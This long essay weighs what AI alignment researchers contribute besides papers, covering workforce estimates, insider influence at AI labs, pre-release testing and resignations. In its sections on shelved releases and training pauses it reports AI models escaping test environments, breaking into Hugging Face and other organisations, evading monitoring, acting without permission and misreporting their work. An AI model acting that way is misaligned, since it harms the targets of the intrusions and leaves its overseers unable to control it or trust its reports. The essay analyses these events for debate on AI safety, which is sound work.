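# What a large alignment workforce contributes besides research

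## The claim that researchers matter for more than their research

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. The alignment workforce consists of the researchers who do this for a living, usually at a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), a non-profit, a university or a government institute. "AI safety" is a looser, broader term that also covers people who campaign, write policy or test models for dangerous abilities.

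Some people in the field think that research output, meaning papers, methods, tools and findings, is mostly the wrong basis for judging a researcher. They think a researcher's indirect effects, meaning changes the researcher causes by any other route, could outweigh everything that person ever publishes. For example, a researcher might talk colleagues out of a reckless product launch, or explain a technical risk to a minister who would otherwise have heard about it from a lobbyist.

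In 2026, one commenter put the view bluntly, writing that very little of the impact of people in AI safety is "downstream of their research". The commenter was answering someone who worried that perhaps half of next year's newcomers would never catch up with AI systems as researchers, and said this hardly matters. The exchange took place under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by Asya Bergal. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, on a team that pays for capacity-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people to work on AI risk. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She argued in the post, partly from a survey of what had led people into the field, that many of the people whom research and policy organisations now hire would do more good by founding organisations that bring in others.

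When asked where the impact does come from, the commenter said that most of it comes from helping people understand what is going on with AI, what is at stake and what might reduce the risk. Some comes from building tools that could, for example, help nations or companies coordinate. The commenter was also asked whether this view rested on a belief that current alignment work is useless, and replied that most of it is, as is most work in any field, but that the view about impact does not depend on this.

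"Very little of the impact comes from research" is a stronger claim than "most work is useless", which describes only the typical paper. A field in which 95 papers in 100 achieve nothing can still owe its whole value to the other five. For the stronger claim to hold, even the best papers must add up to less than the talking, advising and persuading. The commenter also said that one more piece of technical alignment work is quite unlikely to make a big difference, while allowing that a few neglected directions deserve real investment. But nobody in the exchange offered any measurements, so this is an informed opinion that leaves much room for disagreement, as the rest of the thread shows.

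One person replied in the thread under Bergal's post that people need research ability to get opportunities, even if research is not the point. Mentors and collaborators, they argued, gain nothing from working with someone who cannot contribute, so that person gets fewer openings of every kind. They conceded that this applies much less to policy and communications work. The commenter who had put the claim most starkly answered that if the worry was about fewer recruits reaching the AI companies, fewer would be "a plus not a minus". That commenter therefore rejects influence from inside the companies, which other people would list among the first of a researcher's indirect benefits. "Researchers matter for more than their research" combines several claims, and someone can accept some of them while thinking that other supposed benefits do harm.

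### Whether current alignment research is useless

Some of the harshest critics work in the field themselves. They accuse it of "streetlighting", a term from the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because that is where he can see.

The proposed mechanism is selection. One newcomer takes on a problem that might decide whether a very powerful system is safe, such as how to get a model to report what it knows when it could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. After some months she realises, correctly, that she has made no progress, and leaves for policy work. Another newcomer picks a tractable problem, writes a paper and wins the next grant. Funders can see his progress more easily than they can judge whether the problem matters. If this continues for a decade, tractable topics fill the field.

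The argument explains well why the field would look the way it does even if the work were worthless. It does not show that the work is worthless, because the tractable problems might also be the right ones to work on. To reach that conclusion, the critics need the further premise that what works on today's models will not carry over to systems far more capable than people.

A short post called *PSA*, whose full title says that almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment, set off an argument about whether alignment researchers matter for more than their research. Its two authors, neither of whom works on alignment, counted the Alignment Research Center (a small theoretical group), probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some people at universities or working alone. They wrote that the rest of the safety community does more indirect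 work, such as measuring what models can do, assessing risks, advising on policy, or researching "control", which tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. They later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and stressed that they took no position on whether this division of labour was a mistake.

In a long reply under *PSA*, a commenter disputed the count, arguing that many people work on aligning existing systems and that many of the techniques will probably stay important as systems grow more powerful. This work includes finding ways to supervise a model on tasks that people struggle to check, finding ways to look inside it, and learning how its training carries over to new situations. Counting this work, the commenter wrote, "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work. But the commenter also agreed with much of what the critics said. Incremental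 work has attracted much more investment than methods meant to hold at any level of capability, partly because many researchers now hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and work out the rest along the way. The commenter saw a real chance that the incremental methods will break down if AI progress suddenly speeds up, or will never work very well at all, and thought that machine learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism movement (through which many people came into AI safety) all underrate the more foundational work.

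Others in the discussion described the opposing intuition that researchers who aim to make current models behave will drift towards the methods that are easiest now, which may work only because the models are still weak.

Nobody can test this yet, because the experiment would require the system in question. The defenders seem to have the stronger argument on the narrow point, because uncertainty about whether the work will apply to future systems doesn't make it "useless". The two sides are closer on the wider point than they sound, since both think that a small share of the workforce is working on the hardest form of the problem.

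Indirect effects add to the value of the research if the defenders are right that it is useful. If the critics are right, these effects are close to the whole case for having an alignment workforce of this size, and it becomes important to know whether they are real.

### Who the workforce is and how large

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that there were about 300 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy (two half-time people make one full-time equivalent). His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the figures at about 600 and 500. The technical workforce had been growing at roughly 21% a year and the non-technical workforce at roughly 30%. The technical estimate is the closer match to the alignment workforce, though it also includes some people who work on AI security or forecasting.

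The technical list has 70 organisations, most of them tiny. The UK's AI Security Institute has the largest entry, at 50 people. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Together, these four companies, which build large models, account for 90 people, or about 15% of the technical total.

Those company figures surprised several readers, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. The method explains some of the gap. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess. For the companies, he counted only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), so he left out an engineer who spends a third of the year on safety. The count would also miss a university researcher whose group never describes its work as AI safety.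 Other errors inflate the count. An early version listed one organisation twice, and the non-technical list includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 25 at a Cambridge centre with a broad humanities remit.

On balance, the count is probably low. One commenter on McAleese's analysis noticed that his 2025 dataset had raised the figures for all earlier years, possibly because each new search found people whom earlier ones had missed. Projecting that pattern forward suggests that the present count should be 50 to 100% higher, which would put the technical workforce between 900 and 1,200. McAleese thought this was a good observation but attributed part of the increase to his newer model, which inflates the early years by assuming that every organisation has had its current staff since it opened.

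*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says the field grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. It also cites an estimate from Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes, that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and only about 300 will complete fellowships of other kinds. These fellowship figures count trainees per year, not people employed in the field. At McAleese's growth rate of 21%, a base of 600 technical posts would grow by only about 125 in a year. Some people will do more than one fellowship, and some will return to a degree or another job, but unless hiring speeds up a great deal, most trainees cannot go on to a full-time research post of the kind McAleese counted.

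80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 past students of one course provider, BlueDot Impact, now hold full-time AI safety roles. They can hardly make up nine-tenths of a field of 1,100, so either the field has grown quickly since McAleese counted it, his count is low, or the two sources define the field differently. A fair working estimate is about a thousand technical researchers, give or take several hundred, and any more precise figure would be a guess.

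Another commenter on McAleese's analysis estimated that the number of people doing capabilities work, whose main purpose is to make AI systems more powerful, is growing by 30 to 40% a year. If so, the alignment workforce is growing but becoming a smaller share of the industry.

### Adding up one person's effects

To compare these effects it helps to write them down in one line:

*total effect = research output + influence inside companies + governance expertise + help in absorbing automated research + weight added to a constituency for caution − costs*

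Influence inside companies means the changes safety-minded employees make to how their employer trains, tests and releases models. Governance expertise is the supply of people whom governments and auditors can hire or consult. Absorptive capacity is economists' term for the ability to recognise, check and use knowledge produced elsewhere, which people mostly get by having done related work. AI systems may come to do most alignment research themselves, with people choosing the problems and judging the results, and those people would need this ability to tell good results from bad. A constituency for caution is a group large and credible enough that companies and governments take into account its wish for slower or safer AI development.

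The downsides include salaries, the time of scarce mentors, any help the person gives to capabilities work, and any safetywashing, where a company uses its safety staff or research to look more responsible than it is.

Nobody has units for this sum, but it is useful as a checklist to avoid counting the same benefit twice or leaving out the costs when arguing for training more researchers. Any of the indirect terms can also be negative, as the commenter under Bergal's post evidently believes about work inside the companies.

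The average effect of people in a workforce can also differ greatly from the marginal effect of adding one more. If *N* people produce total value *V(N)*, the average effect is *V(N)/N* and the marginal effect is *V(N+1) − V(N)*. The marginal effect is what matters to someone deciding whether to join, or to a funder deciding whether to train one more person. If three brilliant people produce nearly all the useful research, the average looks respectable even though the next person to join adds almost nothing.

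The gap between the average researcher's effect and an additional researcher's effect may differ by type of contribution. A government office with no technical staff gains far more from its first expert than from its twentieth. With a public letter, the first ten signatures may achieve nothing, while the seven-hundredth helps make it hard to ignore. Evidence that the average researcher has some indirect effect is therefore weak evidence of what the next thousand trainees would add.

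A person's impact also depends on what would have happened without them. Suppose a safety team has one vacancy and two equally good applicants, Ana and Ben, and whoever holds the post produces 10 units of value a year. Ana gets the post and leaves a job where she produced 3 units a year, while Ben takes a job where he produces 4. Their combined output is 10 + 4 = 14. If Ana had not applied, Ben would have filled the post and she would have stayed in her old job, for a total of 10 + 3 = 13. Ana's application therefore adds 1 unit a year, not 10.

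That result depends largely on the assumption that the applicants are equally good. If Ben would have produced only 6 in the post, the total without Ana is 6 + 3 = 9, and her effect rises to 5. According to 80,000 Hours, some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants but few have what the employer wants, and the best candidate is often significantly better than the runner-up. 80,000 Hours has an incentive to see it that way, because its purpose is to steer people into such careers, and it gives no figures for the size of the gap. It also reports that employers sometimes struggle to fill a post at all, in which case nobody else would have taken the post in Ana's place.

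Indirect effects complicate the example, but they favour the claim. Employers choose between applicants mainly on skill, so Ana and Ben may be almost equally good researchers but quite different in other ways. Ana might object to a rushed release, for example, while Ben might stay quiet. In that case, hiring Ana instead of Ben barely changes the company's research, and her effect on the company comes mostly from what she would do differently when it is about to make a mistake.

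## How safety-minded employees influence an AI company

An employee who objects to a rushed release changes something only if the objection reaches someone who can delay the release and has a reason to listen. Safety-minded employees usually try to gain this influence by running the tests on which a release depends, setting up safeguards undemanding enough for the company to tolerate, advising senior people, or changing what their colleagues think. These take different skills, so someone who is very good at detecting deception in a model may be bad at persuading a vice-president.

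### Running the tests before a release

Frontier AI companies test new models before releasing them, and executives learn much of what they know about a model's bad behaviour from the testers. To influence the company's decisions, a tester needs access to the unreleased model, the skill to catch behaviour the model may conceal, and a company rule or habit that ensures bad results are taken into account.

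OpenAI has a rule of this kind, at least formally. Its board's Safety and Security Committee makes the final decision on whether to release a new model, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

Employees have more access to a company than outside experts do. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators the access that an employee would have. Two months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside organisations that would work inside the company, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The blogger thezvi agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but praised the choice of assessors. One of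 the four, Apollo Research, can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell its team unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Employees learn such things in casual conversation, though they usually can't publish them either.

Safety testers have limited influence because they work for the company whose models they test. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, a company can reassign its testers, shorten their schedule or lower the standard a model has to meet, and the testers can do little except complain or leave.

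### Proposing safeguards cheap enough to be accepted

Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) makes the best-known argument that a handful of worried employees is worth having even in a careless company. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to limit the damage a misaligned model could do. He imagined a company where about ten staff worry seriously about catastrophe from misalignment, while the rest pay lip service to the risks of AI and are in a great hurry. He didn't claim that any particular company was like this in January 2025. But he thought it quite plausible that the leading company would become like this, and very likely that at least one would if many companies were deploying powerful AI at once.

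The ten can't stop a launch, and they have little political capital. But Shlegeris supposed that the company, like many start-ups, lets people do what they decide to do, so the ten can act as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them. Anything they propose has to use little computing power, because they have only a small share of the company's. It also has to leave other people's work almost untouched, because colleagues who find it a nuisance will get it removed. Shlegeris thought ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from their company within those limits. They could also gather concrete evidence of danger, which might win them more support later.

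The number of safety-minded people matters both outside and inside an AI company. Shlegeris expected many more worried people outside such a company than inside it, and thought the outsiders could multiply the effect of the ten insiders by doing research that the insiders could bring in and use. He also thought that each additional insider matters less as their number grows. In the comments, he said that he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, but that this argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, where many others would try to put reasonable safeguards in place anyway. In 2025, McAleese counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and five at Meta. If Shlegeris is right, the sixth person at a company like Meta would do far more from the inside than the forty-first at Anthropic, though many newcomers would presumably prefer Anthropic.

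A commenter, Zac, replied that Shlegeris "far overestimates the influence and resources" of safety-minded employees. Another, Rohin, drawing on experience at Google, gave the most detailed reason. He thought that almost no useful safeguard could be added without affecting other people's work, because a large company's systems are complicated and under many constraints. Even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. Someone else added that most systems in such a company barely work, so any change must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking them. Rohin eventually accepted one exception, which was checking records of how staff had used the models inside the company.

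They also disagreed about how much of the company's computing power the ten employees would get. Shlegeris had imagined them having 3%. An equal split among about 1,000 researchers would give them 1%, but the person who had persuaded Shlegeris to use the higher figure argued that they could get more because the company would want some of their work for other reasons. Rohin guessed 0.3%, because a company gives the most computing power to the teams it values most, but thought that even 0.3% was enough to do useful safety work.

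In reply, Shlegeris said that Google was a misleading example because its systems are more complicated than most, and that he was mainly thinking of models used inside the company, where there are fewer obstacles. He accepted Rohin's separate criticism that ten alignment researchers picked at random probably wouldn't achieve much, though ten well-chosen people might achieve something. Shlegeris agreed that at least some of the ten would need hustle and political savvy, which he called atypical, though not totally absent, among people in AI safety.

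This concession narrows the argument considerably. A research fellowship mostly selects for research ability, so training another thousand fellows would add politically skilled insiders only by luck. The case for the ten supports placing a few unusual people where almost nobody else is doing the job.

Even those ten people could fail for reasons beyond their control. Other commenters pointed out that the company might keep its teams so separate that the ten never learn what needs fixing, or might decide that people who worry about misalignment are a nuisance and stop hiring them. If AI systems do most of the work, the company's leaders might run the most important project with a small trusted group that leaves the ten out. A company that dislikes evidence of risk could also forbid the ten to publish it, or prevent the research.

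### Advising senior decision-makers

The ten employees Shlegeris describes avoid the executives as far as possible. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful about persuading senior people. In a 2025 online discussion, he described a large company as a bureaucracy of many groups whose opinions may differ. Some train the models, while others handle security, choose which laws the company will support, or make the final decision when a lot is at stake. A chief executive's opinions affect all of them, but so do inertia and chance, and a group can drift a long way from what its leaders would want if none of them is paying attention.

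If that is right, a restrictive policy on speaking to journalists is poor evidence about whether engineers will adopt a safer training method. An insider can find out which groups are open to persuasion and focus on them. This takes time and, above all, trust. Nanda worried that public statements that embarrass the company would lead senior figures to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers", and he was sure that this had already happened to some degree. One researcher's outburst could then make senior figures unwilling to listen to another.

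Paul Christiano has gained more formal authority than most researchers. He helped develop the training of language models on human feedback while at OpenAI, left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He also asked outsiders to judge AI companies by behaviour and results they can verify, which is a sensible standard for his own appointment too. A seat on a committee with power over releases gives much more influence than an adviser's access, but OpenAI's board has only a few such seats, and a large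 workforce doesn't create more of them.

When employees' influence depends on being trusted, they become afraid to risk that trust. Richard Ngo, who worked on alignment and governance at DeepMind and then OpenAI, criticised Christiano's decision and described his own time at OpenAI as a warning. He said that he had joined partly in the hope of making a difference, but that fear of antagonising executives governed many of his actions there. He also said that when the board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023, several senior safety researchers pushed hard to bring him back because they feared losing their influence.

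Those researchers may have had other motives. Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff, so they could reasonably have feared that their colleagues would leave and continue the work elsewhere with less oversight. But if Ngo's account is even partly right, these employees kept their influence by supporting the person they most needed to be able to oppose. Advisers' access to leadership has no effect if they never say anything unwelcome for fear of losing it.

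### Shifting colleagues' opinions

Executives are also limited by what the rest of the staff will accept, so an employee can try to change opinion more widely. This takes the respect of colleagues and preferably a few allies, because a lone dissenter is easy to dismiss as eccentric. Nanda recommended doing this inside the company, for example by circulating a memo that makes the case or posting the most convincing examples of alarming AI behaviour in widely read channels. He expected this to be extremely hard, though easier as AI becomes more frightening. Some staff instead signed a public letter together in July 2026, an approach Nanda had thought more likely to provoke resistance from the company.

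One participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said they used to agree with Nanda but had changed their mind. They thought almost everyone at such a company watches what everyone else seems to think, and very few act on their own beliefs about the risk. They argued that quiet persuasion therefore achieves very little in the long run and may even reinforce the taboo on speaking honestly, while a few people who speak openly can shift the whole group. The participant recalled being afraid to talk publicly while at OpenAI, even when they hardly cared about keeping the job.

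That person's career matches Ngo's, and Ngo later made much the same complaint, so the two may be the same person and shouldn't be counted as independent sources. Nanda, who said he thought his working at Google DeepMind was good for the world, had a reason to defend his job there. Both Ngo and Nanda had worked inside AI companies, but neither listed decisions that quiet persuasion had or hadn't changed.

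The former employee did offer one example from outside the companies. They said years of quiet advocacy in Washington mattered little compared with the sudden change in opinion after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Another participant pointed out that ChatGPT was a demonstration of AI that anyone could try, so the episode is better evidence for the influence of demonstrations than for the influence of brave colleagues. This seems right, and it would mean that employees who can produce a striking test result have more influence than those who can only argue.

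Safety-minded employees can also disagree about what their company should do. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) recounts how Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, pushed to build larger language models partly because he thought they would help alignment research. As Ngo understood it, Christiano opposed this inside the company, while another safety researcher supported it. OpenAI built the larger models, so any employee who persuaded the company persuaded it to go faster.

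### The shelved release and the training pauses

The testers had their clearest recent success on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that in tests the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, tried to use outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* added that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

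The staff's part in OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is fairly visible. Researchers flagged the model's behaviour during testing, and OpenAI then abandoned the launch, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and that the company had to weigh this persistence against the danger that the model would do things nobody had authorised. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quoted Jain as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. The decision is informative because OpenAI gave up a product it wanted to sell.

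But the decision came at the end of a bad summer for the company. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Another had broken into an Australian health database. Altman had publicly supported a call for slower development, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was a day away. Even an executive with no interest in alignment could have seen that it was a bad idea to launch another model inclined to exceed its instructions.

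The incidents explain why OpenAI was ready to refuse a release, but it had to test this model to learn that it was more deceptive than the last one. The comparison with the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, also suggests that an alarming result isn't enough to stop a release. OpenAI began offering Astra to customers in early September even though it had rated the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks as "critical", and it relied on restrictions to limit the danger. The testers deserve some of the credit for the shelved release. It is harder to say how much any one of them deserves, since after that summer's incidents OpenAI would have tested the model carefully whoever was on the team.

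The training pauses of 2026 look more like responses to incidents. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A month earlier, according to Anadolu Agency, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

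OpenAI's September pause shows more of what employees contributed. On 20 September, a research model in training found a way to reach a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. Mint reported that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

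People had to build and watch that alarm before there was anything for it to detect. This is close to what Shlegeris hoped his ten could do, and to the one safeguard Rohin thought such employees might get away with. But outsiders also found flaws in OpenAI's safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research had found in a pilot review earlier that year that agents could keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the flaws affecting the safeguards it had in use, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

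Each pause followed an incident and was either short or limited to part of the company's work. These pauses are good evidence that safety staff can make a company notice trouble and respond, but much weaker evidence that they can get it to pause work before anything has gone wrong.

Legal pressure probably played a smaller part, though it was growing. The White House accord of September 2026, under which OpenAI accepted independent assessment of its safety controls, is voluntary and came a day after the company shelved the model. California did not sue OpenAI until November. Its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen a lawsuit like this in September, so fear of legal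 action may have given the testers more influence. If a court finds the allegation about OpenAI's culture to be true, that would also count against the claim that the staff had much influence before the summer.

### The Superalignment team and Anthropic's dropped pledge

OpenAI's Superalignment team had senior leaders and a public promise of resources, but these were not enough for it to do well. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to work out how to align systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who was the company's chief scientist and a board member. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, over four years.

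OpenAI's promise of computing power to its flagship safety team was less generous than it sounded, because the company's capacity was growing quickly. If OpenAI had one unit of capacity in the first year and tripled it every year, it would have 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units over four years. The team would get 0.2 units each year, or 0.8 altogether, which is 2% of the total. If capacity only doubled each year, the total would be 15 units and the team's share about 5%. A commenter under *Ten people on the inside* made this comparison to show how optimistic it was to expect a careless company to give 3% to ten people, when OpenAI had probably promised its flagship safety team less than that and then taken it away.

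Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. *Fortune*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received its promised share of computing power and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

These employees had asked for resources, won a public commitment to a specific amount, and kept pressing the company to deliver it. No law obliged OpenAI to keep its promise, and no outsider could check how it divided its computing power. ChatGPT had also given every other team a commercial reason to want more of that computing power. Internal politics may explain some of the failure to deliver, since Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in November 2023, then changed his mind, and lost his board seat when Altman returned.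 The team's situation got publicity that might have protected it only after its leaders had left.

Anthropic's case is harder to interpret. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for the models it was building. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased this commitment to avoid slowing development. The new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February, omitted the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A year earlier, Shlegeris had singled out Anthropic as the company with plenty of people who would try to do reasonable things about safety, so a shortage of such people can't explain the change.

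What this case shows about safety staff's influence depends on whether they resisted the change, accepted it or argued for it. If they resisted, they failed to preserve one of the most important commitments the company had made. If they argued for it, they had influence, but in a direction that many people who want more safety staff would dislike. An employee can sincerely think that stopping alone would give a less careful company the lead and make everybody less safe. No incident or new law forced Anthropic to drop the pledge, so competition is the obvious outside explanation, and it would have put pressure on both executives and safety staff.

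The pledge also differed from the pauses later that year in how much delay it could require. OpenAI's September pause delayed it by 11 days, while Anthropic's pledge could have required it to stop for as long as its safeguards fell short, with no guarantee that anyone else would stop too. In September 2026 Anthropic's leaders called on the whole industry to slow down, which is consistent with Anthropic being willing to accept delay if its competitors did the same. More safety staff could have made Anthropic more willing to agree to such a delay, but they couldn't have made its competitors join in.

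## Whether safety staff help the companies they worry about

Some critics think safety researchers may do harm even if everyone ignores them. Employing respected alignment researchers makes a company look as though it has the danger under control, which may help it recruit staff and fend off regulators. Some people who train in programmes meant for safety jobs also go on to take capabilities jobs. If either effect is big enough, the indirect value of the workforce could be negative.

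### Whether staying signals approval

The 2025 discussion in which Neel Nanda recommended quiet persuasion began with a post addressed to safety researchers at frontier AI companies. The post asked them to say publicly, if they believed it, that a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would be better than the present race. It also asked them to press their employers to let staff say such things without retaliation.

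Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, defended the request. He argued that companies justify extremely risky work by pointing to the alignment research they do alongside it. Policymakers often can't tell whether the danger is real, so they look for signs from the people closest to it. They hear alignment researchers on podcasts talking hopefully about techniques, but hardly ever hear one beg the world to stop everybody, including the researcher's own employer. Soares said that several elected officials had reacted to this silence when talking to him. He called the researchers' complicity "a key enabling factor for the race". He thought that if all of them resigned at once and said why, policymakers would be much more likely to realise that something was badly wrong.

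Nanda doubted that a mass resignation would hurt the companies that much, because they can call many kinds of work alignment. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then train it further to follow instructions, stop flattering users and stop exploiting loopholes in its tasks. Most people who do this further training, known as post-training, aren't thinking about catastrophe and wouldn't resign over it. Nanda expected that a company could easily persuade policymakers that their work was alignment research. He thought researchers who left together and spoke out would have some effect as whistleblowers, but wasn't sure how much, especially in the political climate of the time.

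This is a good reply. If a company can replace its alignment researchers without policymakers seeing a difference, the researchers lend it little legitimacy by staying. The awkward consequence is that policymakers also can't tell a serious safety team from a relabelled one, which is when safetywashing works best.

OpenAI kept building and releasing more powerful models after the leaders of its Superalignment team resigned. This is the one partial test so far, and it is some evidence for Nanda's view. But only a few people left, over a period of months, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone left.

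No researcher can make all the others resign. One who leaves quietly barely reduces the company's legitimacy, and the company then fills the post, perhaps with someone less worried. So even if the argument from mass resignation is right about the group, it can be a bad reason for any one researcher to leave.

Soares asked for something milder from individuals. He imagined a researcher on a podcast mentioning in a friendly aside that the whole situation is crazy and that stopping would be better, then returning to the technical conversation. If the company responded by withdrawing permission to discuss research in public, he thought the researcher should press it to reconsider, since a first warning might just be bureaucratic habit. If the company held firm, he thought it would be much better to leave and give this as the reason than to stay. He also doubted that a company that forbids its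 staff to acknowledge the danger would let them influence it in other ways.

Nanda didn't think a company's media policy revealed that much. Large companies generally let employees talk to journalists only if they trust those employees to avoid embarrassing headlines, and communications staff often insist on the right to edit a podcast before it comes out. An employee who causes trouble loses permission. Someone who kept talking to the media after the company said no could be fired, but Nanda saw that as different from being fired for a belief. He acknowledged that people who took his own podcast appearance as his full opinion might draw wrong conclusions, but he thought the influence he kept inside Google DeepMind justified that drawback.

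Nanda also rejected the assumption that safety staff secretly agree with Soares. He thought a ban was politically hopeless and likely to be implemented badly, and he didn't think alignment was so hard that every plan short of a ban would fail. In his opinion, people who consider a ban the most important goal have little reason to work at these companies, and people who prefer smaller steps would be foolish to give up their influence by demanding a ban.

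Several people responded to the request in the same discussion, and they disagreed widely. One, who does capabilities work at Anthropic, said that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement, and that saying such things inside the company had few social consequences. This person saw speeding up AI as a real downside of the job, but thought it valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence. Another opposed a ban or a pause but defended the right of OpenAI's staff to call for one. A third felt good about speeding up AI at OpenAI and thought the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were tiny. Those who were afraid to speak presumably didn't, so the replies can't show how staff in general feel, but they do show that a researcher's silence could mean disagreement rather than fear.

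That ambiguity helps the companies, and Soares seems right that researchers who do want a halt should find some way to say so. But one participant pointed out a drawback to his proposal: a profession that expects its members to make a certain statement will push people into making stronger statements than they believe. Policymakers would then learn less from those statements.

An older argument holds that safety work at these companies does net harm even when the researchers speak freely. A model that follows instructions and rarely produces embarrassing output is easier to sell, so techniques invented for alignment can help fund the next, more powerful model. Christiano's work on human feedback, for example, helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for the public to use. In an argument about whether 80,000 Hours should point people towards OpenAI, one critic put the probability that the company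 had any genuine safety roles at about zero.

The critic's definition explains much of that verdict. The critic counted a role as genuine only if *any* qualified person in it would advance safety faster than capabilities, and few jobs anywhere would have a good effect regardless of who held them. The critic accepted that a strategically minded person might do more for safety at OpenAI than elsewhere, but thought such people didn't need a careers service to tell them about it. That concession resembles Buck Shlegeris's conclusion that the case for insiders depends on choosing unusual ones.

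The usual reply is that if everyone worried about AI refused to work at the companies, the people building the models would hear about the risks only from outsiders they had reason to resent. The companies would still have engineers, but those engineers would have fewer colleagues who could explain why a test result should alarm them. One participant under Asya Bergal's post made a similar point about capabilities researchers who know something about safety, and said they might misuse that knowledge but would also be more likely to change direction if the evidence got worse. The participant guessed that the effect was good on balance, but nobody has measured it. The Anthropic employee who wants a moratorium shows that someone can work at one of these companies and take the risks seriously, though this person was still doing capabilities work.

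### What leaving achieved

Soares pointed to Daniel Kokotajlo as evidence that a departure can make it easier for others to speak. Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, even though this put at risk equity that the *New York Times* later valued at roughly $1.7 million. In May, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign such agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition and released former employees from it, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

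Staying quiet inside the company would probably not have produced this change, because the agreements worked only as long as nobody talked about them. The change also made it less risky for everyone else who had left to criticise the company later. Kokotajlo then helped organise a public letter asking for the right to warn about AI risks. In April 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might escape control. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said the next month that he had read it.

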